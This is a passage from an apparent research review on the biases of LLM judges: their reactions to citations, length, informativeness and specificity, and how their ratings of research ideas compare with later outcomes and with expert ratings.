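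Five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were also biased when the citation was on the better answer, which suggests that the citation lowers their ratings too. Padding lowered all five judges' ratings as well, but raised GPT-3.5's.

This distrust may not be a fault. The citations were fake and some were implausible, so a careful reader might mark an answer down for them. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only a test with real citations could settle this.

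In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) combined true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in more than 220,000 prompts. Adding a citation, whether real or fabricated, raised the hallucination rate in all seven models tested. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. Simple trust in citations would not predict this, because a model that trusted the citation would accept the true claim. The journal's prestige made almost no difference. The models were not choosing the better of two answers, so the results bear only indirectly on judging.

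### Length and the amount of information

Judges often prefer longer answers, and one explanation is that longer answers contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the quality of an answer into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that a reader would accept the answer, and depends on things like correctness, consistency and tone. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the answer is to someone who knows the question. Length is supposed to matter only because it increases information mass.

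The sum is an odd assumption because it adds a probability to an entropy. The experiments test the weaker claim that each part matters when the other stays about the same. GPT-4 answered 805 questions normally, concisely and in detail, then judged the concise and detailed answers against the normal ones. The detailed answers won 65.8% of their comparisons and the concise ones 16.0%. Ten reward models also scored the detailed answers highest on average and the concise ones lowest.

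People's preferences were similar to GPT-4's. In a study with 25 participants, the detailed answers won 61.6% of comparisons and the concise ones 10.8%. GPT-4 preferred the detailed answers about four percentage points more often than people did, and the concise answers about five points more often. A judge that prefers more detail is not necessarily biased, because readers often want it too.

Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for long answers full of broad, unrelated details, and kept the information mass close to that of the normal answers. GPT-4 as judge preferred the normal answers by a wide margin. So breadth alone doesn't make a judge prefer an answer, at least when the extra material has little to do with the question. This condition is close to Bharadwaj and colleagues' vagueness test, but the vague answers in that test stayed on topic.

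Conditional entropy doesn't distinguish useful facts from false ones, or precise statements from unusually worded ones with little content. It therefore can't show whether a judge responds to specificity or just to the amount of material.

### Judges that overlook the picture

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that receive an image, a question about it and two answers, so they can check the answers against the image. In one example, the question was what a park is called. The correct answer was that the image doesn't show the name, while the other answer was an invented name, supposedly inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name. When asked the question directly, the same model correctly replied that the image doesn't show the name.

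The researchers call this informativeness bias. An answer is more informative if it goes further beyond a minimal reply, by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. They had GPT-4o label the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image, and then measured:

informativeness bias = accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy when people preferred the less informative answer

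On one benchmark, GPT-4o as judge was right 85.3% of the time when people preferred the more informative answer and only 26.3% of the time when they did not, a bias of 59.0 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 40.6 points. Length explains only part of GPT-4o's bias, which was still 44.6 points on pairs of nearly equal length.

Without the image, GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell only from 66.5% to 65.5%. The benchmark partly hides the problem because people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of its pairs. Always choosing that answer would therefore have been slightly more accurate than GPT-4o was with the image.

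The effect may be smaller than these results suggest. The pairs are not counterfactual, so those in which people chose the less informative answer may be harder. GPT-4o also decided which answers counted as informative, which could inflate its own score but doesn't explain the other judges' results. The judges' instructions listed depth and level of detail as criteria along with accuracy, but the human annotators used the same criteria and still rejected the invented details.

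Zou and colleagues reduced the bias by making the judge correct both answers against the image before choosing. The judge merged the corrected answers into a single reference text and compared the originals with it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3% on the misleading pairs, which is still slightly worse than guessing, and from 85.3% to 90.1% on the other pairs. Having the judge write its own answer first worked less well, because it then rejected true details that its answer had left out.

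### Writing a detail and approving of it

Srinivas and colleagues found that Pythia models mostly completed phrases such as "Allan Peiper was born in" with a specific answer, even for invented people. One explanation is that a model starts generating a specific answer early, and the correct general answer never comes up. The researchers therefore wrote several correct but general completions for each fact, such as "the country" or "his hometown", and compared them with a wrong specific one. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a phrase, which is lower for more expected phrases. The general completions had lower surprisal in the smaller Pythia models, but the wrong specific completion had lower surprisal in the larger ones. More background about the person strengthened the preference for specifics.

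A simple classifier could usually tell real people and companies from invented ones based on the larger models' internal activations, but the models didn't use this information to write more cautiously.

This is not evidence about judging, because a model that completes a sentence estimates which words are likely to come next, while a judge sees both completions and decides which is better. Encyclopaedias usually follow "was born in" with the name of a town. "His hometown" is true of almost everyone, but it is a strange way to finish the sentence, which may be why the model gives it a low probability. A judge could consider "Melbourne" more likely to be written and still mark it as wrong.

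The park example shows that a model's writing and judging can differ, although in the opposite direction. The model gave the cautious answer when it wrote but approved of the invented detail when it judged. The Pythia models learned only from a large body of ordinary text, so their preference cannot come from the human preference data used to train reward models.

### Do the two sets of findings conflict?

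The experiments differ in at least three ways that could explain the opposite results:

| Experiment | What the judge assessed | What differed between the texts | Could the judge check the detail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Answers to research questions | Many aspects in brief, or one in depth | Only from memory |
| Ji and colleagues | Research ideas | Substance kept, or removed | Mostly not |
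| *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* | Answers to users' requests | Detail added to the worse answer | Often, by knowledge or reasoning |
| Lukassen and colleagues | Answers to users' requests | An invented citation | No |
| Zou and colleagues | Answers about an image | Amount of information | Yes, against the image |

The concreteness and image tests measure whether a judge lets detail make up for an error. The vagueness test measures whether a judge prefers a broad answer to a deep one when neither is meant to contain errors. A judge could fail both kinds of test without contradicting itself. GPT-4o, which was tested in all three ways, chose vague answers about research more often than experts did, was rarely fooled by concrete detail in text, and was badly fooled by informative answers about images.

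Research proposals differ from both cases. Unlike a stated birthplace, a plan to test a classifier on 1,300 problems can't be false before anyone has carried it out, though it can be unwise or unrealistic. Results about false detail in factual answers are therefore weak evidence of how a judge will treat a detailed plan.

Breadth may explain more of the apparent conflict than the type of task does. Under Zou and colleagues' definition, an overview that touches on eight aspects of a question could well count as more informative than a close look at one. The judges in the vagueness test and the image test may both prefer answers that seem to cover more. This would look like a preference for vagueness in the first test and for detail in the second.

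The results are roughly the opposite of what should happen if judges favoured detail only because they couldn't verify it. In that case, the effect would be smallest for images and largest for invented citations. However, the citation test used much newer models than the image test.

### Signs of substance

One possible explanation for these findings is that judges respond to signs of substance without verifying them. Numbers, references, technical terms and a long list of topics all make a writer seem to know the subject. This would explain why added detail misled Auto-J and why GPT-4o accepted the name of the park. It could also explain the result of the vagueness test, if the judges took a wide range of topics as a sign of expertise.

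It does not explain why Kimi-K2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never switched to the answer with added detail, or why judges from 2026 marked down invented citations and padding. These judges seem either to check what they read or to have learned that some signs are unreliable.

The vagueness test also supports this account less than it seems to. The concrete answers had signs of substance too, including exact terms and explanations, and they still lost more often than they should have. The account would predict that result only if it included the assumption beforehand that breadth counts for more than precision, because without that assumption it could explain either outcome.

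Judges sometimes verify the facts and then disregard them. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that inspected the same database transfer and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One of them had also seen a false warning attributed to an expert, and it marked the transfer as failed. Better access to evidence would not have helped that judge, because it had already found the right answer.

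A direct test of the account needs three versions of a statement, and none of these experiments compares all three. For instance, a judge could rate the claims that Allan Peiper was born in Victoria (correct and specific), Australia (correct but general) and Queensland (specific but wrong). A judge that responded only to signs of substance would rate Victoria and Queensland equally, and both above Australia, whereas a judge with specificity bias would rate Australia highest.

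## Ratings of research ideas checked against what was later done

Researchers can check ratings of research ideas a few years later by seeing whether similar work was published or whether the experiments succeeded. Jiang (2026) did this for 200 ideas in *HINDSIGHT* and concluded that LLM judges overvalue ideas that sound novel but never turn into real research. Jiang considered many of the overvalued ideas grand but vague. The evidence for this is weak, mainly because the measure of success probably gives vague ideas lower scores regardless of their worth. In 10 of 26 pairs in a smaller study, a current LLM judge preferred an untested plan to the one researchers had carried out. When researchers carried out 43 ideas, human experts' earlier ratings of the plans were almost no guide to how the projects turned out.

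### How HindSight scores an idea

Jiang's method, HindSight, needs ideas that someone could have had before the outcome was known. The cutoff was June 2023. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote 200 ideas on ten topics in AI, each with a problem and a proposed method. For the 100 grounded ideas, the model started from a paper published before the cutoff, looked up related papers from the same period, identified an open problem and proposed a solution. For the 100 ungrounded ideas, it had only the name of the topic.

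The scoring then has four steps:

1. A program called SPECTER2 converts each idea into a list of numbers that represents its content. It does the same for the titles and abstracts of 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025.
2. For each idea, a search finds the 20 most similar papers and keeps those with a similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 is the maximum. These are the idea's matches.
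3. Each matching paper p gets an impact score, h(p) = 0.6 × c(p) + 0.4 × v(p). Here c(p) is the paper's citation count, rescaled so that the most-cited paper in the pool gets 1 and the least-cited gets 0. The other term, v(p), is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 if it did not.
4. The idea's score is the highest impact score among its matches, or zero if it has none.

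Suppose an idea matches two papers. One appeared at a leading conference and has a rescaled citation count of 0.005, so its impact is 0.6 × 0.005 + 0.4 = 0.403. The other appeared elsewhere and has a much higher rescaled count of 0.1, but its impact is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The idea scores 0.403, the higher of the two impacts.

That is also the median score of the grounded ideas, and nearly all of it comes from the conference term. A paper outside the seven conferences would need about two-thirds as many citations as the most-cited paper to reach 0.4. In practice, the score depends mostly on whether an idea resembles at least one conference paper.

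An idea that matches more papers is more likely to match one from the seven conferences by chance. The grounded ideas had 9.0 matches on average and the ungrounded ones 3.3. About 8% of the papers in the pool came from those conferences, so nine papers picked at random would include at least one such paper 53% of the time, and three papers would 22% of the time. An idea in a crowded field can therefore score well without anticipating anything important.

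### What the judge thought of the same ideas

Qwen3-32B judged all 200 ideas on a scale from 1 to 10. It rated each idea three times, and Jiang averaged the ratings.

| | Grounded ideas | Ungrounded ideas |
|---|---|---|
| HindSight score (mean) | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Ideas with at least one match | 81% | 42% |
| Judge: overall quality | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| Judge: novelty | 6.68 | 7.11 |
| Judge: expected impact | 7.87 | 8.17 |
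| Judge: feasibility | 7.68 | 7.09 |

The grounded ideas scored 2.5 times as high on outcomes, but the judge's overall ratings of the two groups were practically the same (p = 0.584). Most of the gap in outcomes comes from whether an idea matched any paper. Among ideas that matched one, the average outcome scores work out to about 0.37 for the grounded group and 0.28 for the other.

Jiang writes that the judge's ratings did not differ between the groups, but this is true only of the overall rating. The judge rated the grounded ideas as more feasible but less novel and less likely to have an impact, and these differences may have cancelled out. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that LLM ratings of research ideas also tend to cluster in the upper middle of the scale, and this clustering alone would keep two averages close together.

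Jiang also calculated how the judge's ratings correlated with the HindSight scores within each group:

| Judge's rating | Grounded ideas | Ungrounded ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.291 | −0.140 |
| Feasibility | +0.252 | +0.006 |
| Expected impact | −0.225 | −0.150 |
| Overall quality | −0.075 | −0.124 |

The first three correlations for the grounded ideas are statistically significant, and the other five are not. Only the novelty correlation remains significant after correction for the eight tests. The overall rating, which a funder would probably use, was almost unrelated to the outcome in either group.

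Jiang takes the negative correlation for novelty to mean that the judge confuses novel-sounding ideas with ones that anticipate real research. But perfectly accurate novelty ratings could produce the same correlation, because few other people are working on a novel idea, so it is less likely to resemble papers published over the next 30 months.

The judge's training may have contributed too. Qwen3-32B came out in 2025, so its training data probably covered many of the papers in the pool. This could have led it to rate ideas that researchers had since pursued as less novel, which would be correct by 2025 standards.

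### Overhyped ideas and hidden gems

The claim about vagueness comes from a set of case studies. Jiang sorted the ideas into four groups, according to whether they were above the median on the judge's overall rating and on the HindSight score:

| Group | Judge's rating | HindSight score | Grounded | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | High | High | 17 | 6 |
| Hidden gem | Low | High | 23 | 13 |
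| Overhyped | High | Low | 26 | 34 |
| True negative | Low | Low | 34 | 47 |

Jiang calls the overhyped ideas "grand but vague": they propose "holistic frameworks" or "unified approaches". One was a game-theoretic framework for aligning systems of several AI agents. The judge gave it 8.0, but it matched no papers.

The hidden gems were more technical. One was to improve a type of image generator by chaining several models and training smaller models to imitate larger ones. It matched a paper with 53 citations, but the judge gave it only 7.33.

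That rating of 7.33 is only slightly below the 7.44 average for grounded ideas, so it is hardly a rejection. One of the true positives, which matched a paper with 1,397 citations, got 7.67. The judge gave whole-number ratings, so the difference between 7.33 and 7.67 is one point in one of the three rounds.

At least 7 of the 26 overhyped ideas must have matched a paper, because only 19 grounded ideas had no match. Jiang, however, describes the overhyped ideas as scoring zero on HindSight because they matched nothing. Also, only 59 of the 200 ideas are in the two groups with high HindSight scores, which is surprisingly few for a split at the median.

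### Why vague ideas rarely match

Similarities between these ideas and papers ranged only from about 0.91 to 0.98, so the threshold of 0.96 is demanding. An idea probably has to share most of its subject matter with one particular abstract to reach it. The earlier proposal for a framework combining verification, cognitive science and human feedback would overlap slightly with many abstracts without closely matching any.

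Jiang describes the overhyped ideas in much the same way, as "too abstract to match any specific paper". If that is right, vagueness directly lowers the HindSight score, so even a judge indifferent to vagueness would appear to overrate vague ideas.

If researchers carry out an excellent plan and publish the work at a leading conference, a detailed description of the plan would probably match their paper. A vague description of the same plan might not, and HindSight would then score it as a bad idea.

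Jiang's study cannot show specificity bias because it did not measure how specific each idea was and compare this with the judge's ratings. The description "grand but vague" is one person's interpretation of the cases, and that person already knew the scores. The study also used only one judge, an older open model.

The direction of the result is stable, but the 2.5-fold gap between grounded and ungrounded ideas depends on the threshold for counting an idea as matched. Jiang picked 0.96 partly because it separated the two groups well. At 0.93, nearly every idea matched something, and the grounded ideas scored only 1.1 times as high as the others. At 0.965, they scored 3.8 times as high.

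The other choice was to generate the ideas with a model whose training data ran to December 2023, six months past the cutoff. That data could have included papers from the start of the period the model was supposed to anticipate, so some ideas may match later papers because the model was trained on them. Jiang calls the six months a safety margin, but a safety margin would require the training data to end before the cutoff. Both groups of ideas came from the same model, so the overlap doesn't obviously favour either group.

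### When vague ideas match more often

A different way of matching ideas to papers can favour vague ideas instead. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave language models the machine learning papers on a topic up to a certain month and asked for five ideas researchers would pursue next. They then searched the papers from about the next four months for matches.

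As in HindSight, a program first found the papers most similar to each idea, but an LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, then decided which ones matched. It gave each paper 0 to 3 points for addressing the same problem, 0 to 3 for using the same method and 0 to 3 for how fully it realised the idea. To count as a match, a paper needed at least 5 points combined on the first two and at least 2 on the third.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1-mini rate the generality of 832 forecasts without seeing any later papers. The most general forecasts had a match 40.6% of the time, compared with 20.5% for the least general. The correlation between generality and matching was weak (0.17), and part of it may come from differences between the models and topics.

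Generality could have a large effect on match rates. With the most successful prompting method, Qwen2.5-7B wrote much more general forecasts than GPT-4.1, a much stronger model (6.58 against 3.58 on a 12-point scale). At least one of Qwen's five ideas had a match 94.9% of the time, compared with 75.6% for GPT-4.1. Counting only matches that got full marks for realising the idea reduced this lead only from 19 to 16 percentage points. Li and colleagues point out that this stricter rule doesn't control for generality, because a paper can easily realise an undemanding idea.

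The judge may be right to match a general idea to many papers. "Someone will improve how language models check their reasoning" is a safe prediction because plenty of papers would fulfil it. The problem is treating a fulfilled prediction as a sign of a good idea. Under this method, the judge might well have matched the game-theoretic framework that HindSight scored at zero to a paper.

Human judgements don't provide a clear standard for matching either. In an earlier version of the study, eight annotators judged whether ideas matched papers, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.135, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

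Counting rare similarities more heavily gives less credit for generic overlap. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has an LLM compare two ideas on features such as the type of contribution and the research plan. Each feature has a weight of −log₂(p), where p is how often human papers share that feature with a close neighbour. A feature shared half the time gets a weight of 1, and one shared a sixteenth of the time gets a weight of 4. A proposal that resembled later work only in being "a new framework" would get very little credit.

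Even with better matching, publication would be an incomplete measure of an idea's worth. *Sci-Reasoning* (2026) notes that an idea with no matching paper may still be a valid direction. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) warns that its matching score rewards mainstream and incremental work and can give a low score to an original idea that nobody has pursued.

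### Untested rewrites and the plans researchers carried out

Another approach is to test whether a judge prefers research that people have already done to an untested alternative. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) did this with 26 published projects. The starting point for each project was an early version of its idea. For five projects, this came from a previous paper by some of the same authors. For the other 21, a language model reconstructed it from the published paper's title and abstract, leaving out the main contribution.

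Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote two descriptions in the same format. The authors' version was based on the published paper's abstract with the results removed. The other was a rewrite of the early idea, which the model produced without a literature search and nobody had tested. All 26 papers came out after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have copied the authors' version from memory.

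Claude Opus 5.5 compared the two descriptions without being told which was which. It judged each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if the two verdicts agreed.

| Criterion | Preferred authors' version | Preferred untested rewrite | Verdicts disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| Excitement | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Feasibility | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Effectiveness | 10 | 13 | 3 |
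| Overall quality | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Novelty, with literature search | 13 | 9 | 4 |

The judge preferred the rewrite on overall quality in 10 pairs and the authors' version in 13. It tended to rate the rewrites as more feasible, even though nobody had tried those plans. With so few pairs, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 8 would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

The novelty results don't fit Jiang's account very well. If LLM judges generally overrated plans that sounded original, the rewrites should have done well on novelty and excitement, but they lost heavily on both.

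It is also unclear how much the study shows about vagueness, because nobody measured how specific the two versions were. The rewrites were longer, at 641 words on average against 504, and the judge may have been responding to length. An untested plan can be better than the one researchers chose, and no human experts compared the pairs.

The literature search gives the clearest hint of how vagueness could help a plan. The judge picked out each version's claims to novelty, searched for related papers published before the authors' own, and then compared the versions again on novelty. The authors' versions led the rewrites 19 to 3 before the search and 13 to 9 after it. In all four pairs where the judge reversed its preference, it switched to the rewrite, though four pairs are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.125).

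Li and Chen read the judge's explanations to find out why. The authors' versions made claims in busy areas of research, where the search found similar recent work. Several claims in the rewrites were too vague for the search to find anything comparable, so the judge did not challenge them, which gave them an advantage. Li and Chen recommend that a judge record such claims as unsupported instead of counting the lack of contrary evidence in their favour.

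The search was used only for novelty, so the study doesn't show whether it would have changed the judge's overall preferences.

### A citation taken as a lack of originality

A related problem appeared when Li and Chen piloted a different experiment comparing several ways of having a model improve an idea. One method required the model to cite the papers behind each change. Another had it revise the idea in response to criticism, without access to the literature.

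The judge repeatedly counted the first method's citations against it. In one case its explanation was that another paper had already reported the main hypothesis and that the description itself cited that paper. It gave the higher novelty rating to the version without access to the literature, which made bolder claims that nobody had checked.

The objection may have been correct, since a hypothesis that another paper has already reported isn't new. But the comparison was unfair because the judge checked only one version. The version without citations might have repeated earlier work just as closely, but it gave the judge no papers to compare it with. An applicant who wanted a high novelty rating from this judge would do better to leave out the related work.

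This differs from the distrust of citations that Lukassen and colleagues found, where the references were invented and added nothing to the answer. In the pilot, the judge accepted the citation and treated it as evidence against the idea. The pilot covered only three starting ideas, and the method with citations generated about 5,000 tokens per run, against about 14,000 for the method without them, so the overall results are not a fair comparison. The judge's explanations still show what it criticised.

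### What happened when people carried out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people carry out the ideas, whereas the studies above all judge ideas by their descriptions or by papers that resemble them. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea within their preferred topics in language processing. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper.

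Experts had already rated the plans in an earlier study. A new group of 58 experts now reviewed the finished projects, without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average ratings out of 10:

| | Human ideas, as plans | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as plans | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
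| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas received significantly higher ratings than the human ideas on all four measures when both were still plans. After people carried out the ideas, the AI ones received lower ratings on all four, although these differences were not significant with only 43 projects. Ratings fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure.

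Within each group, a plan's rating was a poor predictor of how the project would turn out. The correlations between the two sets of ratings ranged from −0.08 to +0.21 for human ideas and from −0.32 to +0.17 for AI ideas. The groups are small, so the true correlations could be quite different. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rating of AI ideas runs from about −0.48 to +0.32. Even so, experts are unlikely to have been good at predicting outcomes.

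HindSight has no human judges, so it can't show whether experts would have predicted the outcomes better than Qwen3-32B did. Si and colleagues' results suggest that experts might not have done better. A weak link between ratings and outcomes is therefore poor evidence of a fault unique to language models.

### Whether vagueness explains the fall in ratings

The study gives little evidence that vagueness explains why the AI ideas looked good only on paper. The researchers who carried out the ideas could change the details of an experiment but not the central method. They changed or filled in the details of prompts 13 times for the 19 human ideas and only 7 times for the 24 AI ideas, so by this measure at least, the AI plans were more fully specified.

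Another problem was that some AI ideas included concrete plans that were not or could not be carried out. One proposed having native speakers of several languages rate a model's output, which a reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used an LLM judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers dropped planned human evaluations from six AI ideas in this way, although excluding those ideas did not change the overall result. Another AI plan named a dataset that does not exist. A false detail can also make a research plan look stronger, and a reviewer may not notice it until somebody tries to use it.

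Reviewers of the plans also tended to assume that the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements that the first group had mostly overlooked.

Si and colleagues ended the project most relevant to specificity bias and left it out of their analysis. The participant had found the assigned idea so vague that they had to invent parts of the method, so the project no longer tested the original idea. Excluding it was reasonable, but it means the study can't show what happens to the vaguest ideas.

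Carrying out an idea tests it more directly than matching it to later papers, but it is expensive. *IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that the result also depends on the skill of whoever does the work. That skill matters most when the idea is vague, because the person carrying it out has to supply more of the substance.

Automation could reduce the work involved. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns written ideas into code, runs the experiments and returns the results. The system samples ten versions of the code for each idea. Researchers could run all ten and use the variation in results as a rough measure of how much the description left open. They could then check whether judges give higher ratings to ideas that leave more open, without matching any text to later papers.

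## How model ratings differ from expert ratings

LLM judges approve flawed research plans much more often than experts do, and they tend to score ideas in the upper middle of the scale. Both tendencies can lead them to overrate a vague idea, but neither is a preference for vagueness. When experts and LLM judges compared research questions in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026), the judges tended to choose narrow questions and the experts broader ones. Some judges agree with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but such a judge could still have a consistent bias.

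### What an expert can do with a detail

An expert can test the details of the earlier classifier proposal against what they know, but the framework proposal contains very little they can test. They may remember that another group has already trained such a classifier, or suspect that 1,300 problems will contain too few wrong steps to measure the expected gain. They may also notice that the classifier proposal has no measure of false alarms.

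These checks can lower a score as well as raise it. An expert who recognises the classifier as old work will mark it down, while the framework proposal may go undetected, as the vague claims did in Li and Chen's literature search. Experts could therefore rate a concrete plan either higher or lower than a model does.

An LLM judge that sees only the text can make the same checks from memory, and it was trained on far more papers than any expert has read. But *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* points out that much of what scientists know about failed approaches is in abandoned notebooks, rejected grant applications and lab conversations. Little of this gets into training data, so a judge may fail to flag a plausible step that usually fails.

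Experts don't always make these checks either. In the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers of the plans mostly overlooked the missing comparisons that reviewers of the finished projects noticed.

### Flawed plans that models approve

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, tested whether models can spot a flawed research plan before anyone runs the experiments. They took papers submitted to ICLR and had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the hypothesis and planned experiments, leaving out the results. They labelled a plan sound if reviewers had given the paper a high soundness score, and flawed if the score was low. Twelve models then classified 641 sound plans and 458 flawed ones, once with a neutral prompt and once with strict instructions to reject any plan that was not clearly strong.

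| Model and prompt | Flawed plans approved | Sound plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, neutral | 74.0% | 91.8% |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 19.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4, neutral | 35.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, neutral | 71.8% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 27.8% | 66.4% |

The strict prompt mostly made the models reject more plans of every kind. Claude Opus 4.6 became more accurate overall, but GPT-5.4, which had been the most accurate model with the neutral prompt, rejected every plan.

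The conference reviewers had seen the results, so some of the "flawed" plans may have seemed sound to someone who hadn't. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine learning researchers read 327 of the plans without the results, one researcher per plan. With the neutral prompt, the average model approved 64.8% of the plans that these researchers rejected.

The published rates imply that the experts agreed with the conference reviewers on 260 of the 327 plans, or about 80%. GPT-5.4 agreed with the reviewers on about 67%, the highest figure for any model with the neutral prompt. The experts read the same plans as the models, so the missing results can't explain this difference.

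Ho and colleagues did not measure how specific the plans were. All the plans came from finished papers, and the extraction kept dataset and baseline names, so probably none was as vague as the framework proposal. The models were therefore too lenient towards fairly concrete plans. A vague plan might benefit from the same leniency, but that would not give it an advantage over a concrete plan with a flaw.

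When the researchers changed 100 sound plans so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The researchers conclude that the model catches severe flaws but misses subtler ones.

ScholarEval, a system that searches for related papers before scoring an idea, still approved 65.7% of flawed plans at the strictest threshold reported, compared with 73.3% of sound ones.

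### Scientists rating ideas based on their own papers

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* reports the largest comparison of expert and model ratings. The researchers collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted the puzzle behind each paper, and 26 language models proposed hypotheses about it without seeing the authors' own hypotheses. Participating authors each rated five of the proposed hypotheses from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue them. Removing careless responses left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

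Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of o4-mini that searches the web) rated the hypotheses with the same instructions. No judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any criterion. The scientists often gave weak hypotheses very low marks, whereas the judges rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

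This clustering alone could make a judge seem to favour vague ideas. Suppose that experts give a vague idea 2 and a concrete one 7, while a judge gives them 6 and 7. The judge has overrated the vague idea by four points, but it still rates the concrete one higher. It would have overrated a concrete idea with a fatal flaw just as much. Researchers can't distinguish this leniency from specificity bias by comparing only average scores.

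Comparing ideas in pairs avoids differences in how raters use a scale. The researchers built 5,000 pairs in which the same scientist had rated one hypothesis above the other. When they inferred a judge's choice from its separate scores, agreement with the scientists was near chance or worse. The o4-mini judge, for example, matched the scientists' novelty preferences only 43% of the time. Near-identical scores probably explain part of this, since a tie can't match a preference. Judges that compared the two hypotheses directly agreed with the scientists 53% to 61% of the time, but their choices shifted when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

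The 61% figure is close to how often experts agree with each other on similar tasks. In an analysis of 26,731 conference submissions, two independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61.0% of the time. Those reviewers read complete papers, so the comparison is only a rough one. A small model trained on the scientists' own ratings reached 69% on the novelty of biology hypotheses, which was better than the prompted judges. The text therefore contains more information about scientists' preferences than the judges were using.

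The judges also rated model-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1 gave the model-written hypotheses 7.30 on average, against 6.20 for the authors', and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 against 4.36. However, the scientists rated only the model-written hypotheses, so their scores can't show which group was more novel.

The scientists' ratings are not a neutral standard either. The scientists knew that a model had written the hypotheses. They were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue any hypothesis, whatever its rated quality. Nobody measured how specific the hypotheses were, so the study can't show whether vagueness explains any of the disagreement.

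### Narrow questions that judges preferred

Sinhahajari and colleagues tested research questions instead of plans or hypotheses. They had a language model reconstruct the questions that 746 recent computer science papers had set out to answer. People checked 50 of these reference questions and found that the papers addressed all of them. Six language models then read the earlier work that had influenced each paper, looked for gaps and wrote five "specific, answerable" questions of their own.

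Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap. The researchers compared the highest-scoring of a model's five questions with the single reference question, which gives the model a large advantage. If a judge scored all six questions at random, without ties, the best of the five would beat the reference 83% of the time. When Gemini judged all six side by side, GPT-5.5 won 79.3% of the comparisons on non-obviousness, which is weak evidence of a preference for the model's questions.

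The comparison with experts is more informative. Two experts read 50 pairs, each with a reference question and the best of GPT-5.5's five, without knowing which was which. They chose the less obvious question:

| | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the reference | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

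Both experts leaned towards the reference questions, while both judges leaned towards GPT-5.5's. If the researchers used the judges' own scores to choose the best of five, that may explain some of the judges' preference. It is less likely to explain why the experts leaned the other way.

The experts said that many of the model's questions were phrased like research gaps but stayed too close to the background papers. For example, a narrow question might be whether a paper's method still works on a second dataset, while a broader one might be what makes such methods fail.

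The same judges could detect this narrowness when asked about it, yet they rated narrow questions as less obvious. They scored each question from 0 to 3 for how closely it was tied to one paper, dataset or metric. The reference questions averaged 0.47 and GPT-5.5's averaged 1.17, even though the researchers counted only the least narrow of its five.

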